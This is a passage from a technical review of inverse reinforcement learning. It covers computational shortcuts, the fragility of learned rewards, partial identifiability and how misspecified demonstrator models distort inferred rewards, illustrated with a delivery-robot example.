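Economists had a nested loop of this kind in the 1980s. In dynamic discrete choice, a researcher infers people's preferences from their repeated decisions. John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, which Rawat and Rust describe, has an outer loop that adjusts the reward parameters to make the recorded choices more likely. For each setting of the parameters, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation to predict the choices. When the reward is linear in its features and economists' standard assumptions about unobserved circumstances hold, the calculation is nearly identical to maximum causal entropy IRL.

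The inner loop requires a lot of computation. Economists usually solve it by policy iteration, which converges in a few steps, but each step solves a system with one equation per state, which takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations for $|S|$ states. A model with five continuous variables, each divided into 20 values, has 3.2 million states, so each step can take on the order of $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Models in which each state leads to only a few others can require much less computation.

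In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving the forward problem for each trial reward. With enough data, a researcher can estimate the demonstrator's choice probabilities from how often each action occurs in each state. These probabilities describe how the demonstrator will act later, so the researcher needs to calculate the discounted feature totals that follow each action only once, at the start. Finding the weights that make the recorded choices most likely is then an ordinary regression problem. A reward with $K$ features requires solving only $K+1$ systems of equations in total.

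However, errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over into the reward, and the estimates are poor in states that rarely appear in the data. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed how to reduce this problem by using the fitted reward to improve the choice probabilities, fitting the reward again, and repeating. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as nested loops fitted to the same choices, with less computation. Rawat and Rust also cite 2026 work by Oğuz and Bray that rewrites the Bellman equation to remove the inner loop, with speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. IRL therefore doesn't require solving the forward problem afresh for every candidate reward, although this is a common approach.

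### The cost of the inner loop in robotics

For a robot with continuous movements, solving the forward problem usually means reinforcement learning by trial and error. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, call this "a rather strange inversion", because it makes reinforcement learning, a hard problem, a subroutine of imitation, a presumably easier one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes much of the computation to exploration. Each time the reward changes, the learner may have to search the whole environment for high-scoring behaviour, although the demonstrations already show where to find it.

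That paper's solution is to start the learner's practice runs from states that the expert visited. A robot learning to get through a maze, for example, could start near the exit and practise the last few turns without first finding its way there. Wu and Choudhury instead add the expert's moves to the store of past experience that the learner trains on, and use the expert's actions when estimating the value of a state. On four simulated robots, their method reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.1 to 18 times as fast as a standard maximum entropy method.

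Another way to save time is to stop the inner loop early. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method that Rawat and Rust discuss, represents the reward with a neural network and runs only a few steps of policy optimisation between reward updates. It reweights the sampled runs to correct for the policy not yet being fully optimised for the current reward. Adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL also alternate, updating the classifier and then the policy.

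A policy that lags behind the reward can distort the next reward update. Suppose $\theta$ in the two-route example has reached its correct value of 1.39, but the half-trained learner still takes route A on only 60% of trips. Without a correction, the gradient is 0.2 when it should be 0, and $\theta$ rises too far. Once the policy catches up, the learner takes A too often, and $\theta$ has to come down. Such errors can make training unstable when neural networks replace $\theta$ and the policy.

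### Limiting each change to the reward

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, try to make the alternation stable by limiting how far the reward can move in one update. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions under the policy that is optimal for the reward $r_\theta$. Evaluating it exactly means solving the forward problem for every $\theta$ under consideration. Chen and colleagues replace it with an approximation, $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$, which keeps the policy fixed at the one that is optimal for the current reward. The approximation is good for small changes in the reward and less reliable for large ones. They prove that

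$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C \max_{s,a} |r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)|$$

The two sides are equal when the reward does not change. Any update that raises the right-hand side above its current value therefore also raises the true likelihood. The idea comes from trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits changes to the policy while the reward stays fixed. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the exact optimal policy in every round.

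The constant $C$ is so large that the theorem gives little practical help. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 111,000. Changing the reward by at most $x$ at each step can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by at most $2x/(1-\gamma)$, or $20x$, while the penalty for that change can be as high as $111{,}000x$. The penalty exceeds the gain for any discount factor, so the update that maximises the right-hand side is always to leave the reward unchanged. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the likelihood never falls.

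Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large to use. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with a coefficient that increases after the reward changes too much and decreases after it changes too little. PIRO also trains the policy only partially in each round, so the theorem does not cover it and the evidence for its stability is experimental.

Chen and colleagues tested PIRO against twelve other methods on nine simulated tasks, nearly always with a single demonstration, and it had the highest score on eight. On a four-legged walking task, it scored 5,967, compared with 5,383 for the best alternative and 5,926 for the expert. Its learning curves were steadier than most others. On a task of turning a pen with a robotic hand, it scored only 254 to the expert's 1,063, though the alternatives scored below 50. The extra control made one round of PIRO take 96 to 178 seconds,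 compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL, but Chen and colleagues argue that faster convergence makes up for this.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A reward that works well while it is learned in alternation with a policy can still fail when it is reused afterwards. During training, the reward only has to improve the policy that is learning alongside it. Later, an engineer may freeze the reward and train a new policy from scratch, perhaps for a different robot. The new policy performs badly at first and visits states that the old one had learned to avoid. The reward may be badly wrong in those states, even if the original policy performs perfectly.

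McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of short runs, as in RLHF, and repeatedly updated the reward as the policy improved. This policy, which they call the sampler, supplied the runs. After training, they froze the reward, trained a new policy (the "relearner") on it from a random start, and scored the relearner by the true reward. A simulated judge made the comparisons and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so a wrong behavioural model cannot explain the relearner's failures.

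McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, to run, varying the sampler's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five relearners on each reward. With more practice, the samplers improved but the relearners did worse. They suggest that a well-practised sampler produces mostly good runs, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the transition from bad behaviour to good. The model would then distinguish between good runs but give poor guidance to a beginner.

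A second experiment showed the problem more clearly in a grid of 20 by 20 cells, where an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The samplers mostly stayed there, which left little data about the other room, and the reward network sometimes assigned spuriously high rewards to cells in it. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five reward networks, the spurious rewards shrank and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

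These experiments are small and use simple true rewards, and in another grid world, extra training for the sampler did not harm the relearners. Still, McKinney and colleagues reasonably conclude that a method should be described as learning a policy if its reward can train only the policy that was trained alongside it. A policy may be enough if the goal is one robot in one environment, and the engineer can then discard the reward.

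Similar failures occur when the reward comes from demonstrations. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) describes experts that pursued both a specific task and a general preference, such as how fast to move. IRL trained an agent to show the same preference, but a new agent trained with the final reward on exactly the same task did not acquire the preference. The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. In *EvIL* (2024), new policies trained on a finished IRL reward stopped improving at a mediocre level for three simulated robots and earned a negative true reward for a fourth.

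*EvIL* also reports a remedy that combines several reward models and resets the policy during IRL. Resetting brings unskilled behaviour back into the training data, so the reward continues to learn from it. New policies then did much better, although some learned slowly. But starting from a trained policy does not always solve the problem. *BC-IRL* (2023) transferred both the reward and the policy from AIRL to new versions of a reaching task and continued training, and the success rate was still only 38% in one of the harder settings.

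Other methods have produced rewards that work for a new learner. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that policies trained from scratch on rewards from maximum entropy IRL and from its own method came close to the expert's performance. PIRO's reward for landing a simulated spacecraft could also train a policy to land in wind absent from the original environment, with some failures. A good sampler can come with a reward that works for a new learner or one that doesn't, so the direct test is to freeze the reward and train a new policy on it. McKinney and colleagues recommend that researchers do this more often.

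## What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

More varied data might have prevented the failures in McKinney and colleagues' experiments, but IRL also has a limit, called partial identifiability, that more data of the same kind does not remove. Suppose an observer watches the owner steer the delivery robot long enough to learn the exact probability of every action in every state. Many reward functions, some very unlike the owner's, still predict exactly those probabilities.

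### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Many different reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. The simplest example is a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and characterises the full set of rewards consistent with an observed policy being optimal.

Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $a_1$ be the label for whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The values of the states under the demonstrator's policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The reward in the present state is the same for every action, so the policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on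 average, meaning $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in the same way:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

These inequalities are linear in $R$. The zero reward always satisfies them, and so do positive multiples and sums of solutions. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the solution that separates the demonstrator's policy most widely from the alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently. This avoids the zero reward, but it is a heuristic, because the owner's behaviour doesn't show that the owner's preferences are as strong as they could be.

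A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more. With a zero reward, a Boltzmann-rational owner would take both routes equally often, so an owner who takes the road on 89% of trips must have some other reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what remains unknown under the maximum causal entropy model. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward function produces that policy and gives the states those values:

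$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

In a town with 1,000 junctions and four actions at each, the reward function has 4,000 entries. The four probabilities at a junction add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per junction, or 3,000 in total. The other 1,000 are the values $v(s)$, which behaviour does not determine. Setting them all to zero gives the logarithm of the action probabilities, the reward that is useful only for copying. According to Cao and colleagues, the ambiguity arises because each choice reflects the sum of an immediate reward and the value of what comes later, but does not show how much each contributes.

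### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it changes how a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. An observer can therefore infer the scale of the reward only if they know $\beta$.

Potential shaping is harder to detect. It uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number for each state, and lets the reward depend on the next state $s'$:

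$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s)$ when it enters a state $s$ and loses $\Phi(s)$ one step later. Discounting shrinks that loss by a factor of $\gamma$, so the two cancel. Over a whole run, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and this is the same for every policy. The cancellation works for any transition function. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* also give the converse, that adding any other kind of term will change the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward.

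Suppose the school yard has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0. The step into the yard now earns −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, and the step from the yard to the door earns 10 − 10 = 0. The returns are still 6 for the yard route and 8.1 for the road. The owner's behaviour is therefore equally consistent with a reward function that gives 6 for entering a school yard and nothing for delivering a parcel from there. Anyone who inferred the owner's values from this reward function would wrongly conclude that the owner values entering the yard, which the original reward penalises.

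Shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action also leaves behaviour unchanged if the average reward stays the same. Suppose the customer is out and the robot can try a neighbour, who is at home half the time. The owner's reward is 2 if the neighbour takes the parcel and 0 if nobody answers, an average of 1. A reward of 1 for both outcomes has the same average, so it leads to the same behaviour.

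Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer knows $\beta$ or $\alpha$, all the ambiguity under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models comes from potential shaping, moving reward between outcomes, or both. The ambiguity is much greater when the demonstrator is optimal, because the reward can then change in any way that keeps the same actions best in each state.

### Using the reward where it was learned, and elsewhere

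These ambiguities are harmless if the machine optimises the reward in the environment where IRL learned it and the demonstrator follows the assumed model. Potential shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and moving reward between outcomes does not change returns. Under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, every reward that fits the behaviour therefore ranks all policies as the true reward does, so a robot that earns 6 for entering the yard still takes the road.

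Skalse and Abate's guarantee is weaker for an optimal demonstrator. The learned reward has the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that condition, an owner who always takes the road might be indifferent between routes and take it out of habit. The zero reward would then fit the owner's behaviour, and a machine that optimised that reward could do anything. Even when the condition holds, the learned reward may rank suboptimal policies wrongly, which matters if training stops before reaching an optimal policy.

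The guarantee no longer holds for any of the three models in a new environment. Suppose the neighbour moves away, so nobody ever answers, and the robot could instead leave the parcel in the porch for a reward of 0.5. The learned reward for trying the neighbour is still 1, so the robot goes to the empty house. The true reward for this is 0, so the regret is 0.5 each time. Writing the reward as $R(s,a)$, without the next state, does not help, because the value for "try the neighbour" is then the average from the old environment, which is 1.

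Potential shaping can make the problem worse. Suppose an engineer stores the shaped reward as a table of states and actions, with 6 for "enter the yard" at the depot. The school then locks its gate permanently, so the action leaves the robot at the depot, where it can try again. Trying forever at 6 per attempt returns 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, compared with 8.1 for the road, so the robot keeps pushing at the gate and never delivers anything.

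Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, the distance between a reward and its negative. They prove that whenever the transition function changes, even slightly and in a single state, the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour span the full distance of 1 in the new environment, whatever the demonstrator does. Their example is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right or diagonally right with equal probability. Two rewards can agree there and yet lead the agent in opposite directions once the grid is no longer slippery.

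A tiny change is enough because the amount of reward moved between outcomes can be very large. Rewards of −99 when the neighbour answers and 101 when nobody does also average 1. If the neighbour is at home 51% of the time instead of 50%, the average falls to −1 and the robot switches to the porch, even though the true value of trying the neighbour has risen to 1.02.

The same applies to the discount factor, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next. With a potential of 210 on the yard, entering it earns 186 and the step to the door earns −200. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the yard route still returns 6. At $\gamma = 0.89$ it returns 8, slightly more than the road's 7.9, although the yard route's true value is then only 5.9.

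These worst cases show that a perfect fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee safe transfer, but not that learned rewards usually fail when transferred. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to return −99 and 101. Skalse and Abate note that the prospects improve if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm also favours simple rewards.

There is little evidence on how often a reward that fits observed behaviour will transfer badly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In a toy domain with only two experts, a different reward reproduced both experts' behaviour for each pair of discount factors tested. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. This result comes from one small domain, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined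 to contrived examples.

### Observing the demonstrator under different conditions

Observing the owner's choices under new conditions can remove the ambiguity by showing which reward is wrong. Suppose the owner is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ and chooses between the neighbour and the porch. While the neighbour is at home half the time, both the true and the learned reward predict that the owner will try the neighbour in 62% of cases. After the neighbour leaves, the learned reward still predicts 62%, but the true reward predicts 38%.

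Cao and colleagues prove this for demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model. In their setting, an observer sees two policies for the same reward in environments with different transition functions or discount factors. Each policy leaves one unknown value per state. Setting the two formulas for $R(s,a)$ equal gives one equation for every state and action. In the town with 1,000 junctions, this makes 4,000 equations for 2,000 unknowns. If the environments differ in the right way, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that this happens exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank $2|S| - 1$, or 1,999 in this town.

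The theorem assumes that the reward is the same function of state and action in both environments. But the average reward for trying the neighbour falls from 1 to 0, so the assumption holds only if the observer treats "parcel handed over" and "nobody answered" as states and attaches the rewards to those.

Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations can be unstable. If two environments differ only in their discount factors, 0.9 and 0.89, a potential of $X$ on the yard changes the value of the yard route by $0.01X$. An error of 0.1 in estimating that value then becomes an error of 10 in $X$. Two nearly identical environments may therefore identify the reward in theory but require an impractical amount of data.

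A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. As time runs out, the demonstrator's choices depend less on the distant future, which helps the observer separate immediate rewards from later ones. For example, suppose transitions are certain, the robot can wait at the depot, and it can reach every junction within 20 steps. Cao and colleagues show that the policy for a task of 21 steps then determines the reward up to a constant. The observer has to know how the policy changes from step to step and what reward, if any, comes at the deadline. The reward function must not change over time.

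A learner that can change the environment can choose the conditions that reveal most about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the learner can choose any transition function, it needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as behaviour can reveal. When only a fixed list of environments is available, choosing the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

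*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives the first guarantees for how many demonstrations such a method needs. Its algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a reasonable estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much each possible change to the reward would alter the expert's behaviour in each environment. If a change would not alter behaviour in an environment, as with potential shaping, no number of demonstrations there can detect it. The algorithm next requests a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, updates its estimate and repeats the process.

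After $n$ rounds, the largest regret across the available environments is proportional to $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. In an environment outside the list, some error may remain however many rounds are run. The analysis also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known $\alpha$. Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or friction is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time. Varying the circumstances of someone's life to learn what that person values would be much harder.

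### Restricting the reward in advance

Another approach is to assume something about the reward before looking at the behaviour. One common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. This would rule out the shaped reward in the yard example, which adds 9 to one action at the depot and nothing to the other.

Adversarial IRL, the method that let the disabled ant learn to crawl, uses this idea. Its classifier contains two learned functions, one for the reward and one for a potential. During training, the potential can absorb any shaping that helps the classifier, and the engineer discards the potential afterwards. If the reward function can depend only on the state, it can contain little shaping of its own.

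The neighbour example shows why the proof for adversarial IRL requires an environment without randomness. Rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes and rewards of 1 and 1 both depend only on the state that follows, so assuming that the reward has this form does not decide between them. Periodic environments, which Cao and colleagues discuss, are another obstacle. A robot that has to move one square at every step on a chessboard alternates between black and white whatever it does, so a bonus for white squares has no effect on its behaviour. If the robot later gains the ability to stand still, a large enough bonus will make it stop on a white square. The assumption that the reward depends only on the state may also be false, for example if the owner cares how fast the robot drives as well as where it goes.

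Rawat and Rust describe identification as a challenge that IRL shares with dynamic discrete choice. Economists commonly deal with it through a normalisation. They take the discount factor and the distribution of the unobserved influences on choice as known, and set the reward of one reference action, such as waiting, to zero in every state. In Cao and colleagues' formula, setting $R(s,a_0) = 0$ for the reference action $a_0$ gives

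$$v(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_0)\, v(s') - \alpha \log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$$

This is one equation for each unknown value, and the equations have exactly one solution. The rest of the reward follows from it.

The normalisation picks out a single reward, but behaviour cannot show whether it is the right one. Suppose the owner's true reward for waiting in the school yard is −1 per step and an economist sets it to zero. Keeping the behaviour the same then requires giving the yard a potential of −10. The inferred reward for entering the yard becomes −12 instead of −3, and the reward for the step from the yard to the door becomes 20 instead of 10. The inferred reward still predicts behaviour correctly in the existing town, but anyone who used the −12 to decide how much to spend on a fence around the yard would spend far too much.

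### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can also postpone choosing a reward function and keep the whole feasible reward set, which is every reward function compatible with the demonstrations. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) gives algorithms that estimate this set from a fixed collection of demonstrations.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several imperfect demonstrators. Someone has to set an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The feasible set is the set of rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Each new demonstrator adds a linear constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow.

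In the delivery example, suppose a delivery is worth 10 and only the penalty for crossing the yard is unknown. The owner crosses the yard on 11% of trips and loses at most 0.25 per trip on average compared with the best route. The penalty must lie between about 0.6 and 3.2, because outside that range the owner's mixture of routes would lose more than that. A second person always takes the road and loses at most 0.1 per trip, so the penalty is at least 0.8. Combining the two people's behaviour narrows the range to between about 0.8 and 3.2.

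If the road closes, crossing the yard is better than staying at the depot for every penalty in that range, so the robot can go ahead without knowing the exact figure. If it could also hand the parcel to a courier for a reward of 7, the courier would be better for some penalties in the range and the yard for others. The robot would then need more information to choose, which is clear from the set of rewards but would not be from a single learned reward.

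Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators' different mistakes rule out enough of the wrong rewards, the feasible set can shrink to rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error that the feasible set avoids. But a constant reward always remains in the set, so a machine that has to optimise one reward still needs a rule for choosing it. The method also depends on correct limits. If the true penalty were 5, the owner would lose about 0.45 per trip, so a stated limit of 0.25 would exclude the true reward.

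## How a wrong model of the demonstrator gives a wrong reward

The ambiguity in the previous section remains even when the learner's behavioural model is exactly right. Real models are always wrong to some degree, and their errors pass into the learned reward. Suppose a person can have a prize worth 10 now or one worth 15 in five steps. If their discount factor is 0.9, the later prize is worth only 15 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 8.9 to them now, so they take the 10. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 calculates that the wait reduces the prize's value by only 5%, and infers from the person's choice that the later prize is worth less than 10/0.99⁵ ≈ 10.5. If a machine uses this estimate to choose for the person between that prize and another worth 12, both available immediately, it picks the 12 and the person loses out on 3. More data would not correct the mistake, because the person makes the same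 choice every time.

Chan, Critch and Dragan measured the effect of such errors in *Human irrationality* (2021). They simulated demonstrators with various biases, then inferred each demonstrator's reward using either the correct model of its bias or a Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. Some biases made inference easier when the learner used the correct model. In one grid world, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead for it to see. A learner using the Boltzmann model treats this as evidence that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one.

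### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard behavioural model before the learned reward goes wrong. They treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. Let $f$ be the model the learner assumes and $g$ the one that actually describes the demonstrator. The learner observes $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and with unlimited data it settles on some reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The assumed model is robust to the error if every such $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$, which can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

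| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ only |

The Boltzmann model therefore works fairly well even when it misdescribes the demonstrator. The owner of the delivery robot could take the road on 60% of trips or on 99%, for any reason, and the learner would still infer that the road is best. The learner goes wrong when the demonstrator usually takes a worse action, which can happen under maximum causal entropy. Suppose the true penalty for the yard is only 0.6, so that the yard route returns 8.4 and the road 8.1. If the road has a spare pavement, an owner who follows the maximum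 causal entropy model with $\alpha = 1$ values the road at 8.7 and takes it on 58% of trips, so a Boltzmann learner wrongly concludes that the road is the better route.

A wrong $\beta$ only rescales the differences in value between actions, so it preserves their ranking, but this is guaranteed only in the environment where the learning took place. Suppose the penalty is 3 again, the owner takes the road on 89% of trips, and the learner assumes $\beta = 2$ when the truth is 1. It infers that the routes differ by 1.05 instead of 2.1. With the value of a delivery fixed at 10, this puts the penalty at 1.95. The robot still takes the road, but if roadworks lengthen that route to five steps, the road returns 6.6 and the yard route appears to return 7.05. The robot then cuts through the yard, although that route actually returns 6.

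### Small errors in the discount factor and the transition function

None of the three models is robust, by either standard, to any error in the discount factor or the transition function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the mistake, the worst-case distance between the learned reward and the true one is at least 0.5 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, which means the two rewards can have almost nothing in common. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had still presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a reward that ranks policies nearly correctly.

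The proof relies on pairs of demonstrators who behave identically. One owner might have the usual reward, and another the shaped reward from the previous section, which gives 186 for entering the yard and −200 for the next step. If both discount at 0.9, they behave alike, so a learner has to infer the same reward for both. But at 0.89 the first reward favours the road and the second favours the yard, so a learner that assumes 0.89 must be wrong about at least one owner's reward.

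How much harm this does depends on how the reward is used. If a Boltzmann learner assumes the wrong discount factor, and the machine plans with that same factor in the same environment, the two errors cancel. The learner picks a reward that makes the person's most frequent actions best under that factor, so the machine takes those actions. In the example of the two prizes, it would take the 10, as the person did. The error matters when the machine combines the reward with a different discount factor or environment, or when someone treats the reward as an account of what the person values. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with that last use. They point out that published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, and that there is much evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor.

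A wrong transition function has similar effects. Suppose the owner doesn't mind the yard, but knows that the gate is unlocked on only a third of attempts. Trying the gate is then worth 7.86, slightly less than the road. If the learner's transition function has the gate always open, then under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ it infers from the owner's preference for the road a penalty of about 1.1 for entering the yard.

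Even with the right parameters, a small change in the observed policy can greatly change the inferred reward. If every number in the owner's original reward were a thousand times smaller, the owner would take the road on 50.05% of trips, and an owner with the opposite reward would take it on 49.95%. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness. But they acknowledge that the proof involves only demonstrators who hardly care about anything, and that setting a minimum size for the reward would be a natural way to exclude them.

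### Whether a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a parameter vector $\theta$ and measure its error by squared distance. They measure the behavioural model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$.

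Their worst case is as bad as Skalse and Abate's. When actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who almost matches the model but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter $\theta$ determines which end of the range is better. The learner sees one action. The demonstrator follows the assumed model except when $\theta$ is below 0.001, when actions in a window a trillionth wide around the observed one become a billion times as likely. The window still contains less than 0.1% of the probability, so the two models barely differ. But if the observed action is near 1, the learner infers a $\theta$ near 1, while someone who knew the demonstrator's real model would infer a $\theta$ near 0.

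Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data. They rule it out by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least some $c > 0$ in every direction. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action that has started to lose favour cannot regain it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

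$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so work on better models of people should pay off.

They show that when the discount factor is wrong, the divergence is at most $2|A|R_{\max}/((1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*))$ times the difference between the two factors, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3. This is very large, equal to the divergence when a person always takes the same action and the model gives that action a probability of 0.07%. The bound falls to zero as the model improves, but it guarantees little for errors of a realistic size.

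The experimental results are better than the bound. In grid worlds where simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too much about the near future, small modelling errors led to small reward errors. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the inferred reward steadily improved. In all these tests, however, the learner only had to infer one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

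Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance between two rewards doesn't show whether they rank policies alike. Rewards of 10 for a delivery and −3 for the yard are far from rewards of 20 and −6 by this measure, although both rank all policies in the same order. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.003 are very close to rewards of −0.01 and 0.003 but rank all policies in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They give a simple navigation problem that violates their condition, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could give someone a catastrophically bad reward without their knowing it.

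The two sets of theorems are compatible. Potential shaping does not change behaviour, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and no positive $c$ exists for a family of rewards that includes it. The bound can apply only after the designer has narrowed the candidate rewards enough to exclude shaping, as in the tests with one unknown number. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the candidates may avoid some of their negative results. For example, if only one transition can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the true reward must be among the remaining candidates. Villin and colleagues restrict rewards to weighted sums of known features. They report that their transfer guarantees still hold under an error such as a wrong $\alpha$, with an additional loss proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

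### Separating preferences from biases

The person who took 10 now over 15 later may care less about the future, or may want the later prize but lack the patience to wait. A helpful machine would take the 10 in the first case and wait in the second. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a machine cannot infer both the person's biases and their reward from behaviour alone, without assuming a behavioural model.

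They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward at all can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. If the delivery robot's owner always takes the road, all of these descriptions fit:

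- The owner plans well, wants parcels delivered and dislikes crossing the yard.
- The owner wants nothing and takes the road regardless.
- The owner gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take, and never looks beyond the next step.
- The owner gets a reward of −1 for each of those actions, and always picks the worst action available.
- The owner hates deliveries, enjoys crossing the yard and plans perfectly for the worst outcome.

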